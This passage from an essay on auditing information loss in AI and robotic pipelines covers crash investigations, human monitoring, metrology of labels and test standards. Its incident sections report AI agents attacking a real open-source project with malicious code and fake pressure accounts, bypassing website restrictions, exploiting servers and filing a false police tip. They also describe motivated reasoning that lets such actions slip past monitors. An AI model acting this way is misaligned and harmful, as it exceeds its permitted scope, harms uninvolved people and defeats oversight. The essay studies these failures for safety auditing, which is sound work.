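Few studies directly measure what log summaries omit. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of the field, stresses that a summary is useful only if it is faithful to the evidence, and notes that some researchers score this by hand because automatic measures miss errors. A test with known signals would be more informative. The tester could write pairs of logs that differ only in one hazardous event, summarise both, and count how often the summaries of the hazardous logs mention the event. If 70% of them do, and the rest are indistinguishable from summaries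 of safe logs, no monitor that reads only the summaries can exceed 85% accuracy on these pairs.

### Human monitors

People can also miss a hazard for different reasons. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide successful monitoring into three requirements: the relevant information has to be available to the person in time, and the person has to detect it and interpret it correctly.

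Suppose a tester stages 100 close encounters between the warehouse robot and a worker. In 70 of them, the operator's screen shows something that it would not show for a pallet. The operator marks 50 of those 70 as unusual and correctly reports a person in 40 of those 50. Of the 60 misses, 30 are failures of availability, 20 of detection and 10 of interpretation. The tester also needs runs with pallets, because an operator who always reported a person would have no misses in the runs with workers.

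The remedies are different in each case. A more detailed log or a faster display makes information available. Clearer screens, ranked alerts and training help people detect it. For interpretation, Gaube and colleagues recommend clear standards for what counts as a problem, and feedback on how earlier cases turned out. Their paper presents a framework and doesn't measure how much any of these remedies helps. They tried the framework in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, mainly to see whether it was practical. In the hiring example, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight in a way that might leave neither feeling responsible.

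The experiments with human readers fit this division. Shin's raters had no record of tool calls, so their main problem was probably availability. The two people who assessed the security analyses had everything they needed and still disagreed in some cases, which suggests a problem of interpretation.

Detection is the hardest of the three to test realistically. People struggle to stay alert through long periods of passive watching, as Gaube and colleagues note, and can end up accepting an AI's output quickly to meet productivity targets. An operator who faces 100 staged encounters in one afternoon expects to see people in the robot's path, while an operator on an ordinary shift may wait weeks for one, so scores from the staged test will probably be too high. A tester can get a more realistic figure by spreading the staged encounters over several months of normal shifts, without telling the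 operator when they will happen.

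## Investigations of failures in operation

Experimenters decide which facts each stage receives, while accident investigators work from whatever records survived. But those records come from complete systems in real use, including the people around them. An investigator can choose a hazard variable after the event, follow it through the records, and look for the point where it stopped affecting what the system did.

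### A pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses the car's recorded data to give the sequence of events to a tenth of a second.

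The hazard variable here is whether someone is about to enter the car's path. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software classified each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", then predicted its path from its class and its earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
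| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, which it needed to calculate the object's speed and direction. It treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. When an object stayed classed as a vehicle or bicycle for a moment, the software predicted that it would continue along its lane. The sensors tracked a person walking towards the car's path for about four seconds, but in that time the software never predicted that the person would enter it.

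The space-saving log had a similar fault, because its latest entry could not be interpreted without the previous status. In an audit of the Tempe car, the loss would appear at path prediction, after the sensors and the classifier. A test of the classifier alone would show that it often chose the wrong class, but not that each change of class also erased the record of the object's movement.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly predicted a collision, but it then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Uber relied on the operator to take over, but the car did not alert her until the pause ended. Even then, the design allowed hard braking only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, as it began to do in this case.

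The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how this design affected the impact speed. The car covered about 22 metres in those 1.2 seconds and hit the woman at 39 mph. If it had started braking at once, within the system's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Removing the pause alone would therefore have made little difference. Braking at once with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. The estimate ignores any delay in the brakes themselves.

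The operator was responsible for monitoring the system. An in-car camera showed that she spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB found that she would have had a clear view of the pedestrian for the last 5.6 seconds, so the information was available but she failed to detect it.

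In the car's video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much further than the video showed. The recording had lost information that was available at the scene, so anyone who judged the operator from the video alone would have underestimated how far the operator could see.

The car also had a braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, but this system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

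The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Stage by stage, the crash resembles the case of the warehouse robot with an independent emergency brake. An attentive operator, the factory brakes or better software might each have prevented the crash on its own, so the records don't support dividing the blame into fixed shares.

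Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes and to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also removed the pause, left Volvo's system on and put a second operator in each car. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. But it also recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions would have helped if her classification had kept changing.

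### A misread collision in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then moved off with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators.

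Before the first collision, the taxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the other car and the pedestrian, according to Exponent's findings as summarised in IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The errors came after the taxi hit her, at 18.6 mph according to Smart Cities Dive. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, lists three: the system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her, and was wrong about the taxi's position. As a result, the taxi kept moving instead of making an emergency stop.

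During these few seconds, the relevant hazard variable changed from whether a person was ahead of the car to whether a person was under it. An audit that traced only whether a person was ahead would have scored the taxi well moments before it dragged her.

The published accounts do not establish whether the second fact was lost at the sensors or after them. If no sensor could register a person under the car, better software could still have helped by keeping a record that a pedestrian had been directly in front and had not reappeared. If a sensor did register her, the fault was in how the software interpreted the signal. Exponent's analysis might settle this, but Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, noted that the public version is heavily redacted. Press summaries may not be a reliable substitute. Luu, a software engineer who published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, read five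 news stories about it and concluded that four were probably written by people who had not read the report.

More information was lost between Cruise and the regulators. Cruise tried to send them a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but only part of it got through because of what the law firm called "internet connectivity issues", as Electrek (2024) reported. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise's statement, one reason was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The law firm found no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). Even without the full video, anyone at the meeting who knew about the dragging could have described it.

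Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. Neither developer still runs self-driving cars. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2021, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

### An attack on a real software project, 2026

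In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was testing whether AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. The agents had live internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts, according to its technical report, as quoted by Willison. In the most serious, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

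*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether Mythos 5 lacked the evidence that the people it targeted were real, or had it and attacked anyway. The model called these people "personas" and stated that they were simulated. The hazard variable is whether the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

Investigators traced one loss of information to the model's notes. Long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once, so a summary periodically replaces the earlier record. In this run, the summaries used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people, so the model then worked from a misleading description.

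The researchers replaced those words with neutral ones and added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue from the edited summary, with a simulator standing in for the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered after about four additions that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued from the summary with all 16 additions, it still kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25.

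The instruction was in the same summary as the facts, so the drop from 25 to 3 shows that the summary influenced the model's behavior. The model could also read the facts, since it answered correctly when asked about them. Whether the model attacked predicted whether the instruction was present with a balanced accuracy of 94%, but predicted whether the 16 facts were present no better than chance. With that summary, the model had the facts, but they did not affect whether it attacked.

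Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in conditions where they said the attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap. Asking a direct question is one way to decode a model's information, so the amount of disregarded information an auditor finds depends on the question's wording, just as a probe's score depends on the probe.

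Mythos 5 also reasoned poorly about the evidence. The project contained an instruction file for an AI coding tool, and Mythos 5 often took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers commonly use such tools. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded any conclusion that let a task continue, but they could not check this without access to the training process.

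When questioned after every turn, Mythos 5 became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on. A fact that the model disregards early in a run may therefore become harder to extract later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two problems behind the company's own incidents and AISI's: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning distorts the fact before the model decides, whereas a model with the second problem can attack even when it has the fact right.

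Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a similar incident in Anthropic's testing, the company's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. AISI noticed its own incident through data transfers, which it could observe without relying on anything the model wrote.

### Incidents at Anthropic

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, and it later found a fourth. The models had been told in the task description that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, so the description was wrong before the models did anything.

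Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the delay in finding the fourth incident, which happened in January. The company's first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap only in August, while gathering records to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The incident had been on record all along, but the record had no effect until someone looked at it.

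An auditor can include such delays in a monitor's score by setting a deadline. Without a deadline, a monitor that finds every incident after seven months and never raises a false alarm has a balanced accuracy of 100%. If the deadline is one day because the people affected need a warning by then, it scores 50%, the same as a monitor that never raises an alarm.

In October, Anthropic disclosed a milder group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. US government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic considers the impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since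 cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police system marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic's records probably showed the submission from the start. If so, the information was available in July but had no effect until somebody looked at it.

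### What a single case can show

A well-documented case proves that a particular loss can happen, which refutes any claim that the stage never loses the hazard variable. It can also reveal faults nobody thought to test for, such as the erased positions in Tempe.

An investigation of a single crash cannot show how often safety-relevant information is lost. For Uber's crash in Tempe, that would require knowing how many people crossed in front of its cars away from a crosswalk, and how often the software changed its classification of them. The cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians. The record of the crash would look the same whether the classification changed in one in five of these encounters or one in five thousand. An auditor would have to count the changes in the logs of ordinary drives, including those without incident.

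In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the 95% interval is about 11% to 35%. The tests used difficult security challenges with live internet access and without the usual safeguards, so the result is very weak evidence about the rate in ordinary use.

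Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios to see how far the behaviour extended, and ran eight models through them several times. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at a security challenge, and the researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
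| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The table shows that the July attack was not an anomaly, but the percentages depend on which scenarios were chosen. GPT-6 Astra also stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it believed they were real.

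In its second search, Anthropic tried to count real incidents across about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is reassuring, but a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The result is even less reassuring if the staff who designed the search had those four incidents in mind.

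It is just as hard to tell from a case report whether a repair worked. The newer models Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 attacked far less often than Mythos 5, so Anthropic may have fixed part of the problem. But the newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. Uber's simulation changed many parts of the software at once, so it can't show which change mattered. Finding that out requires replacing one stage at a time, as in the experiments on agents, though a case report can suggest where to start.

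### Lost or disregarded

In Tempe, the software first discarded the woman's earlier positions and later predicted the collision correctly but didn't brake hard. These are different kinds of failure. Information is lost at a stage if no later component can work out the hazard variable from what it receives. It is disregarded if a later component could work out the variable but the system's action doesn't depend on it.

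The boundary depends on the decoder. Mythos 5 had the fact that the maintainer was real if the decoder is a direct question, but that fact was barely usable if the decoder is whatever process inside the model chose the next action. Both descriptions are correct, but they suggest different repairs. Adding more facts to the summary did not help Mythos 5, while adding an instruction nearly stopped the attacks.

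There is a good case for including ignored information in a loss budget, because a person in the robot's path is in the same danger whether the encoder missed them or the policy ignored them. The warehouse robot's budget would not reveal that the policy had ignored someone. It scored the policy by what an auditor could read from the policy's internal state, so a robot that registered every worker but never braked could have passed.

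However, the budget adds up losses along the chain from the policy's state to the log to the monitor, while the action branches off to the wheels. A fact that doesn't affect the action may still reach the monitor, which can then raise an alarm. Adding such unused information to the stage losses would count it as missing from the monitor's input when it may not be.

The better solution is a separate line under the budget. Suppose the hazard variable can be read from the policy's state with a balanced accuracy of 0.90, as in the invented budget. In the same 800 encounters, the robot brakes in 280 of the 400 hazardous ones and drives on in 380 of the 400 safe ones. The balanced accuracy of its actions is then

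½ (280/400 + 380/400) = 0.825

The separate line would show 0.075 as available but unused, which is more than the policy's stage loss of 0.05.

This line needs a rule, set in advance, that defines the right action in each encounter. Without one, the auditor would also count cases in which ignoring the hazard was reasonable, such as driving slowly past a worker who has stepped clear. With its pause, Uber deliberately disregarded some warnings to reduce false alarms. Under such a rule, the company would have had to state how many missed emergencies it was willing to accept in return.

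Information that one stage ignores may not reach the next. If the robot drives past a worker without slowing, the log contains no "slowed for obstacle" entry, and the monitor can't detect from the log that anyone was there. If a model wrongly writes in its reasoning that its target is simulated, a monitor that relies on that reasoning will make the same mistake. An auditor can prevent this by giving the monitor a source that the policy doesn't write, such as the camera frames in the warehouse or a record of network traffic in a security test.

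## Which reference standards exist and what audits now cover

Physical reference standards exist for cameras. For the later stages of a pipeline, auditors have to use labelled data, constructed cases or human judgement. These are less certain than physical standards and can become less useful once models have been trained on them.

### A reference for each stage

For the warehouse robot, the references might look like this:

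| Stage | Possible reference | Who assigns the value | Main uncertainty | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Targets of certified brightness and size | A calibration laboratory | The figure on the certificate | Targets fade and wear, but training has no effect on them |
| Encoder | Scenes labelled "person in the path" or "clear" | Annotators, or a second instrument such as a laser survey | The chance that a label is wrong | Scenes lose value once models have trained on them |
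| Policy | The right action in each scene | The people responsible for the site, under an agreed rule | Disagreement between people who apply the rule | Labels expire when the rule changes, and policies can learn the scenes |
| Activity log | An independent recording of each run | Whoever compares the recording with the log | Mistakes in matching entries to events | New log phrases need new comparisons |
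| Monitor | Cases built with a known amount of evidence | The program that builds them | Whether the cases resemble real ones | Models can learn the pattern, but the tester can generate new cases |

Only the camera's reference comes with a complete calibration chain, which runs from the target through a calibration laboratory to a national metrology institute, such as the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) or Germany's PTB. Rourke (2026), in *Report from the CIPM Forum on Metrology and Digitalization (FORUM-MD)*, notes that the usual traceability chain is difficult to apply to sensor networks. Suppose the warehouse also has thirty ceiling cameras, and software checks each one against its neighbours where their views overlap. If all thirty drift in the same direction, those checks won't reveal it. Rourke also notes that metrologists still need consistent definitions of terms such as "self-calibration"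 and "in-situ calibration".

A model may memorise a labelled scene, even though the scene doesn't wear out like a target. Suppose a monitor with a true balanced accuracy of 70% has memorised the answers to 30% of the test cases. It will score 79%. In the invented budget, the best possible reading of the log scored only 75%, so the monitor's score would appear to be higher than its input allows. An auditor who sees this should suspect that the test cases have leaked.

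People have to judge what the robot should have done, because no instrument can measure it. If a worker is walking away from the robot, one safety officer may want it to brake and another may only want it to slow down. The auditor needs this judgment as the reference for the separate line on information that was available but unused, and can estimate its uncertainty by having several people apply the rule independently. Their agreement may be poor, as it was among the people who labelled the failed runs in LongRCA Bench.

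### How metrology treats categories

JCGM's uncertainty guide gives no method for stating the uncertainty of a label such as "hazard" or "no hazard". *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025), which comes mainly from NPL, proposes one. The method replaces the single label with a probability for every possible class. These probabilities play the same role as the spread of values around a measured length.

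To summarise the list in one number, the usual choice is entropy, scaled so that it runs from 0 to 1:

H = −(p₁ log_K p₁ + p₂ log_K p₂ + … + p_K log_K p_K)

where K is the number of classes and p₁ to p_K are their probabilities. H is 0 when one class is certain and 1 when all are equally likely. A scene with a 90% probability of "person" has an H of 0.47. Bilson and colleagues also discuss Wilcox's variation ratio, which uses only the highest probability and gives 0.20 for the same scene. Both numbers are legitimate, so a certificate that stated an uncertainty of 0.2 would mean little unless it named the statistic. For a yes-or-no label, it is simpler to report the probability itself.

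A separate error probability for each label is more useful to an auditor than one average error rate. Suppose a test set has 900 clear scenes, each with a 1% chance of being mislabeled, and 100 dim scenes, each with a 30% chance. The expected number of wrong labels is 9 + 30 = 39, an average error rate of 3.9%. But more than three quarters of the expected errors are in the dim scenes, so rechecking only those 100 would remove most of the errors.

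An auditor can also use a label's probability in later calculations, carrying its uncertainty along a chain as the law of propagation of uncertainty does for quantities. For example, if a scene has a 90% probability of containing a person, and a monitor raises an alarm in 80% of scenes with a person and 10% of scenes without one, the probability of an alarm is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

The result depends on how accurate the probabilities are. Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty in a trained classifier: errors in its training data, inputs that don't determine the class, the choice of model, the fitted parameters and errors in new inputs. In their first case study, on classifying land cover from satellite data, the method models four of the five explicitly. In the second, on detecting an irregular heartbeat with a neural network, the method captures uncertainty from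 the data and the model without separating the sources. Neither approach guarantees that scenes given a 90% probability of containing a person will contain one nine times out of ten, so someone has to check the probabilities against a reference.

Producers of physical reference materials have faced the same problem, for example when certifying the species of a plant sample. ISO 33406, *Approaches for the production of reference materials with qualitative properties* (2024), is the international standard for such materials. Its introduction states that the definition of metrological traceability is "inapplicable to qualitative property values". The standard instead describes a documented, unbroken chain of qualitative comparisons, but keeps ordinary traceability for any quantitative measurement that the category depends on.

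In the warehouse, whether a worker is "in the way" depends partly on whether they are within three metres of the robot. A laser survey can measure that distance with ordinary traceability. If the measured distance is 2.98 metres, with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 metres, the probability that the worker is within the limit is about 66%. Only the judgement that the object is a person needs a chain of qualitative comparisons.

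ISO 33406 also allows producers to assign a value from provenance, the known origin of the material. Similarly, an auditor who sends a volunteer into the aisle knows that a person was there without having to recognise anyone in an image. The labels of cases constructed by a program are so reliable because they also come from provenance.

The standard then requires attention to whether the material is uniform, stable and commutable. A commutable material behaves in a test as real samples do. Staged scenes may not be commutable if the volunteers all wear clean, bright vests. The auditor could check by running several encoders on both staged and real scenes. If one encoder does much better than the others on the staged scenes but not on the real ones, the staged set is a poor substitute.

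Bilson and colleagues report that some metrology institutes want to extend the word "measurement" to categories instead of using the separate term "examination". In 2025, metrologists also had no agreed way to express the uncertainty of a category.

### What a faulty reference does

A medical study shows how much conclusions can depend on the labels. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI classifier. The labels for these X-rays and those used to train the classifier came from a public repository. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the same images independently and found 23 of them indeterminate.

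Unaided students scored 60.4% against the original labels and 78.4% against the panel's. These figures don't cover the same images, because the first uses all 50 and the second only the 27 that the panel could classify. The study's counts make it possible to separate the two effects. In the session with AI, students first answered alone and then saw the classifier's answer:

| Images | Labels | Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | Accuracy after |
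|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Original | 60% | 65% |
| 23 indeterminate | Original | 44% | 51% |
| 27 others | Original | 75% | 77% |
| 27 others | Panel | 79% | 81% |

About three quarters of the rise from 60% to 79% comes from dropping the indeterminate images. The rest comes from relabelling the others, which changed the diagnosis for five of them. The panel judged 21 of the 27 images diseased, so always answering "diseased" would score 77.8%. The unaided students' balanced accuracy of 76.4% is therefore better evidence than the 79% that they could tell diseased images from non-diseased ones.

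More seriously, the AI's apparent benefit depended largely on the repository's labels. The benefit was greatest on the images that the panel couldn't classify, where the classifier moved students towards those labels. Because the classifier had learned from the same repository, agreeing with it counted as accuracy. On the other 27 images, scored against the panel, the benefit was small and not statistically significant in the main analysis, although two secondary analyses found a significant effect. The personality trait that best predicted a student's accuracy also changed with the labels.

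Random label errors would have made the benefit look smaller, just as they make a stage loss look smaller. Labels that contain the same errors a component makes can make the benefit look larger. If a robot's encoder learned from images labelled by one contractor, and the auditor buys test labels from the same contractor, the audit will score the encoder as correct when it repeats the contractor's mistakes.

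The panel's grades are also an imperfect reference. Before discussion, its members agreed poorly on the five-grade scale (kappa 0.18), and on average they graded disease as more severe than the repository did. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude only that the results change depending on which of the two expert references is used. They don't claim that either is correct.

Labels also vary with the conditions under which people produce them. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) reanalysed data from five readers who looked for cell nuclei in breast-cancer images, first without software suggestions and later with them. It compared their answers at 1,144 positions with the fixed decisions of a separate AI program. In 19.6% of 5,188 pairs of answers, the reader switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the program. The switches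 were almost evenly split between the two directions (515 and 503), so average agreement stayed at about 55%.

Olayinka then estimated how often the program would agree with a new reader. The estimates ranged from 41% to 65% depending on the statistical assumptions, but the difference between the two conditions stayed close to zero in many of the analyses. An auditor may therefore be able to trust a comparison more than the two scores behind it. Results for individual cases are less stable, which matters when the auditor wants to follow one missed worker through the pipeline. The data also come from just five patients, and because the readers always worked without suggestions first, the study can't separate the effect of the suggestions from the effect of practice.

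Chemists check an instrument with samples of known composition, and the same method can test a person or an AI model that assigns labels. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) gave ChatGPT a correct set of laboratory results and five versions with deliberate errors. When asked neutrally to evaluate the results, ChatGPT found three of the five errors. It found the other two after Lavinda wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong.

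The correct version, included to check for false alarms, drew some speculative doubts, but ChatGPT kept the right yield. Lavinda also scored detection separately from repair. In one case, ChatGPT flagged a wrong unit but kept a conclusion that depended on it.

The pilot is too small to estimate ChatGPT's accuracy. Detecting three out of five errors is compatible with a true detection rate from 15% to 95%, and some of the altered versions changed more than one thing. To show with 95% confidence that a judge misses fewer than 5% of known errors, an auditor would need at least 59 cases with known errors, and the judge would have to catch them all. The auditor would also need a similar number of correct cases to bound the false-alarm rate.

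### New standards and test programmes

In June 2026 DIN, the German standards body, published *Artificial intelligence* (DIN SPEC 92007), a free 34-page document that sets general requirements for test datasets. It has sections on operating conditions, rare cases, representativeness, version control, protection against tampering, and keeping test data separate from the development of the AI system. It requires datasets to be free from errors "to the best extent possible". None of its headings concerns label uncertainty, and "traceability" appears only under version control, which suggests that it refers to record-keeping.

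PTB and the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems proposed the project. Under the project plan (DIN, 2025), a consortium would write the text and decide by simple majority, without publishing a draft for comment. The plan also excluded datasets for testing AI systems that can affect the safety and health of people at work. The published version doesn't apply to the warehouse robot if it keeps that exclusion, but an auditor could still use it as a checklist.

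The plan calls for a high degree of secrecy, so that developers can't fit their systems to the test. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* (2026) is a programme built around this idea. Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. The first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

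The programme is at an early stage. Its July road map, NIST (2026), describes a launch with three tests and results from one model, then four phases of growth towards hundreds of tasks. NIST will publish each score with a measure of uncertainty, but the road map does not require data providers to state the uncertainty of their labels, so a very precise score could still be based on poor labels. AITE also tests whole models, which makes it more useful for comparing them than for finding where information is lost.

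Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a reference. An auditor can reduce this problem by publishing the procedure and keeping the cases private. For the warehouse, the published procedure would specify the lighting, the distances, the volunteers' clothing and how the survey assigns labels. Another laboratory could then stage its own encounters and see whether it gets similar losses. New encounters staged this way would also replace any that had leaked.

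NIST is developing automated checks for agents' workflows, which it calls evaluation probes. These probes are language models that apply strict marking schemes, and they don't read internal states. The demonstration system answers a research question using documents that people chose. For every citation in the system's report, probes then check whether the source supports the claim, whether the report conveys the source's full message, and whether the evidence is strong enough.

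The question about the full message comes closest to measuring how much information is lost at a given stage. If a document warns that a drug is dangerous for children and the report omits this, the information was lost between the document and the report. But the probe itself needs calibration. An auditor could mix summaries containing known omissions with faithful ones, then count how often the probe misses an omission or flags a faithful summary. Because claims are checked against the chosen documents, a false claim can still pass every check if the documents are wrong.

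Metrologists discussed their role in this work at a workshop at BIPM in Sèvres on 11 March 2026. The agenda, BIPM's *AI in a metrological context* (2026), covered both AI as a tool for metrology and metrology for testing AI, and ended with a debate on whether the institutes should "assist or assess". According to Rourke's summary of the panel discussion, the best reference dataset is one that its owners fully understand, which may not be the cleanest one, and they must keep it private. A dataset with 4% of its labels wrong in known places can be more useful than one with 2% wrong in unknown places.

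Speakers also warned that a system's performance can change after deployment, so testing has to continue throughout its life. Jeff Gust of Fluke, which makes measuring instruments, said that AI developers may be pleased with a success rate of 10% or 50% that a metrologist would consider terrible.

### What published audits examine

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews audits that extend beyond a single model to the connections between components, between a system and its surroundings, or between several AI systems. Of the 4,259 documents initially collected, 58 qualified. Of those 58, 65.5% proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

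Davis and colleagues compare these AI audits with those in aerospace, where independent auditors follow a set standard and test the whole system for faults that appear only at that level. Most of the AI audits tested for such faults, which the review required for inclusion, but lacked independent auditors and a set standard. The review reports that nearly 75% were internal. That figure may be too high, because the review seems to count an audit as internal whenever it didn't discuss outside vendors.

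Coverage of the pipeline was uneven:

| Part of the system | Share of documents that examined it |
|---|---|
| Data or input | 88% |
| Model | 67% |
| Output | 66% |
| Interaction with users | 48% |
| Setting in which the system operates | 52% |

An audit can examine several parts without measuring what passes between them. Davis and colleagues mention one that set out to assess systems for diagnosing skin cancer but reported only the accuracy of the model itself. The closest thing to a loss budget in the review is a proposal to use component fault trees, diagrams of how a failure in one component leads to failures in others. A fault tree can show how a missed detection might lead to a collision, but an auditor still has to measure how often each failure occurs.

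Few of the audits concerned machines like the warehouse robot. Only 6.9% of the documents dealt with robots and 5.2% with transport, while 34.5% dealt with healthcare. Access was a common obstacle because the parts of one system often belong to different companies. If the supplier keeps the encoder's output hidden, a robot's operator may be unable to record it, and the budget would then have to treat the camera, encoder and policy as one stage.

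Davis and colleagues searched the literature for their review in November 2024, so it misses nearly all the later work on agents and internal states. They also searched mainly academic databases, where companies' internal audits rarely appear. Their figures are therefore good evidence about published methods up to 2024 but weak evidence about how often companies test their systems stage by stage today.

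### Whether safety can be measured this way

Quality Digest's *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (2026), an article by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, argues that many AI evaluations don't state precisely what they measure or show that the measurement is valid. Louise Wright of NPL, quoted in BIPM's *Keynote presentations from FORUM-MD 2026* (2026), suggests three remedies: traceable training and test data, tests for clearly defined risks, and a statement of uncertainty with every output. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* adds two reasons to involve these institutes: they are independent of developers and already work together across borders.

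These are statements of principle from organisations with an interest in the work, and none describes an AI system that became safer as a result. The knee X-ray case is better evidence, because an ordinary evaluation showed a clear benefit that mostly disappeared once someone checked the reference.

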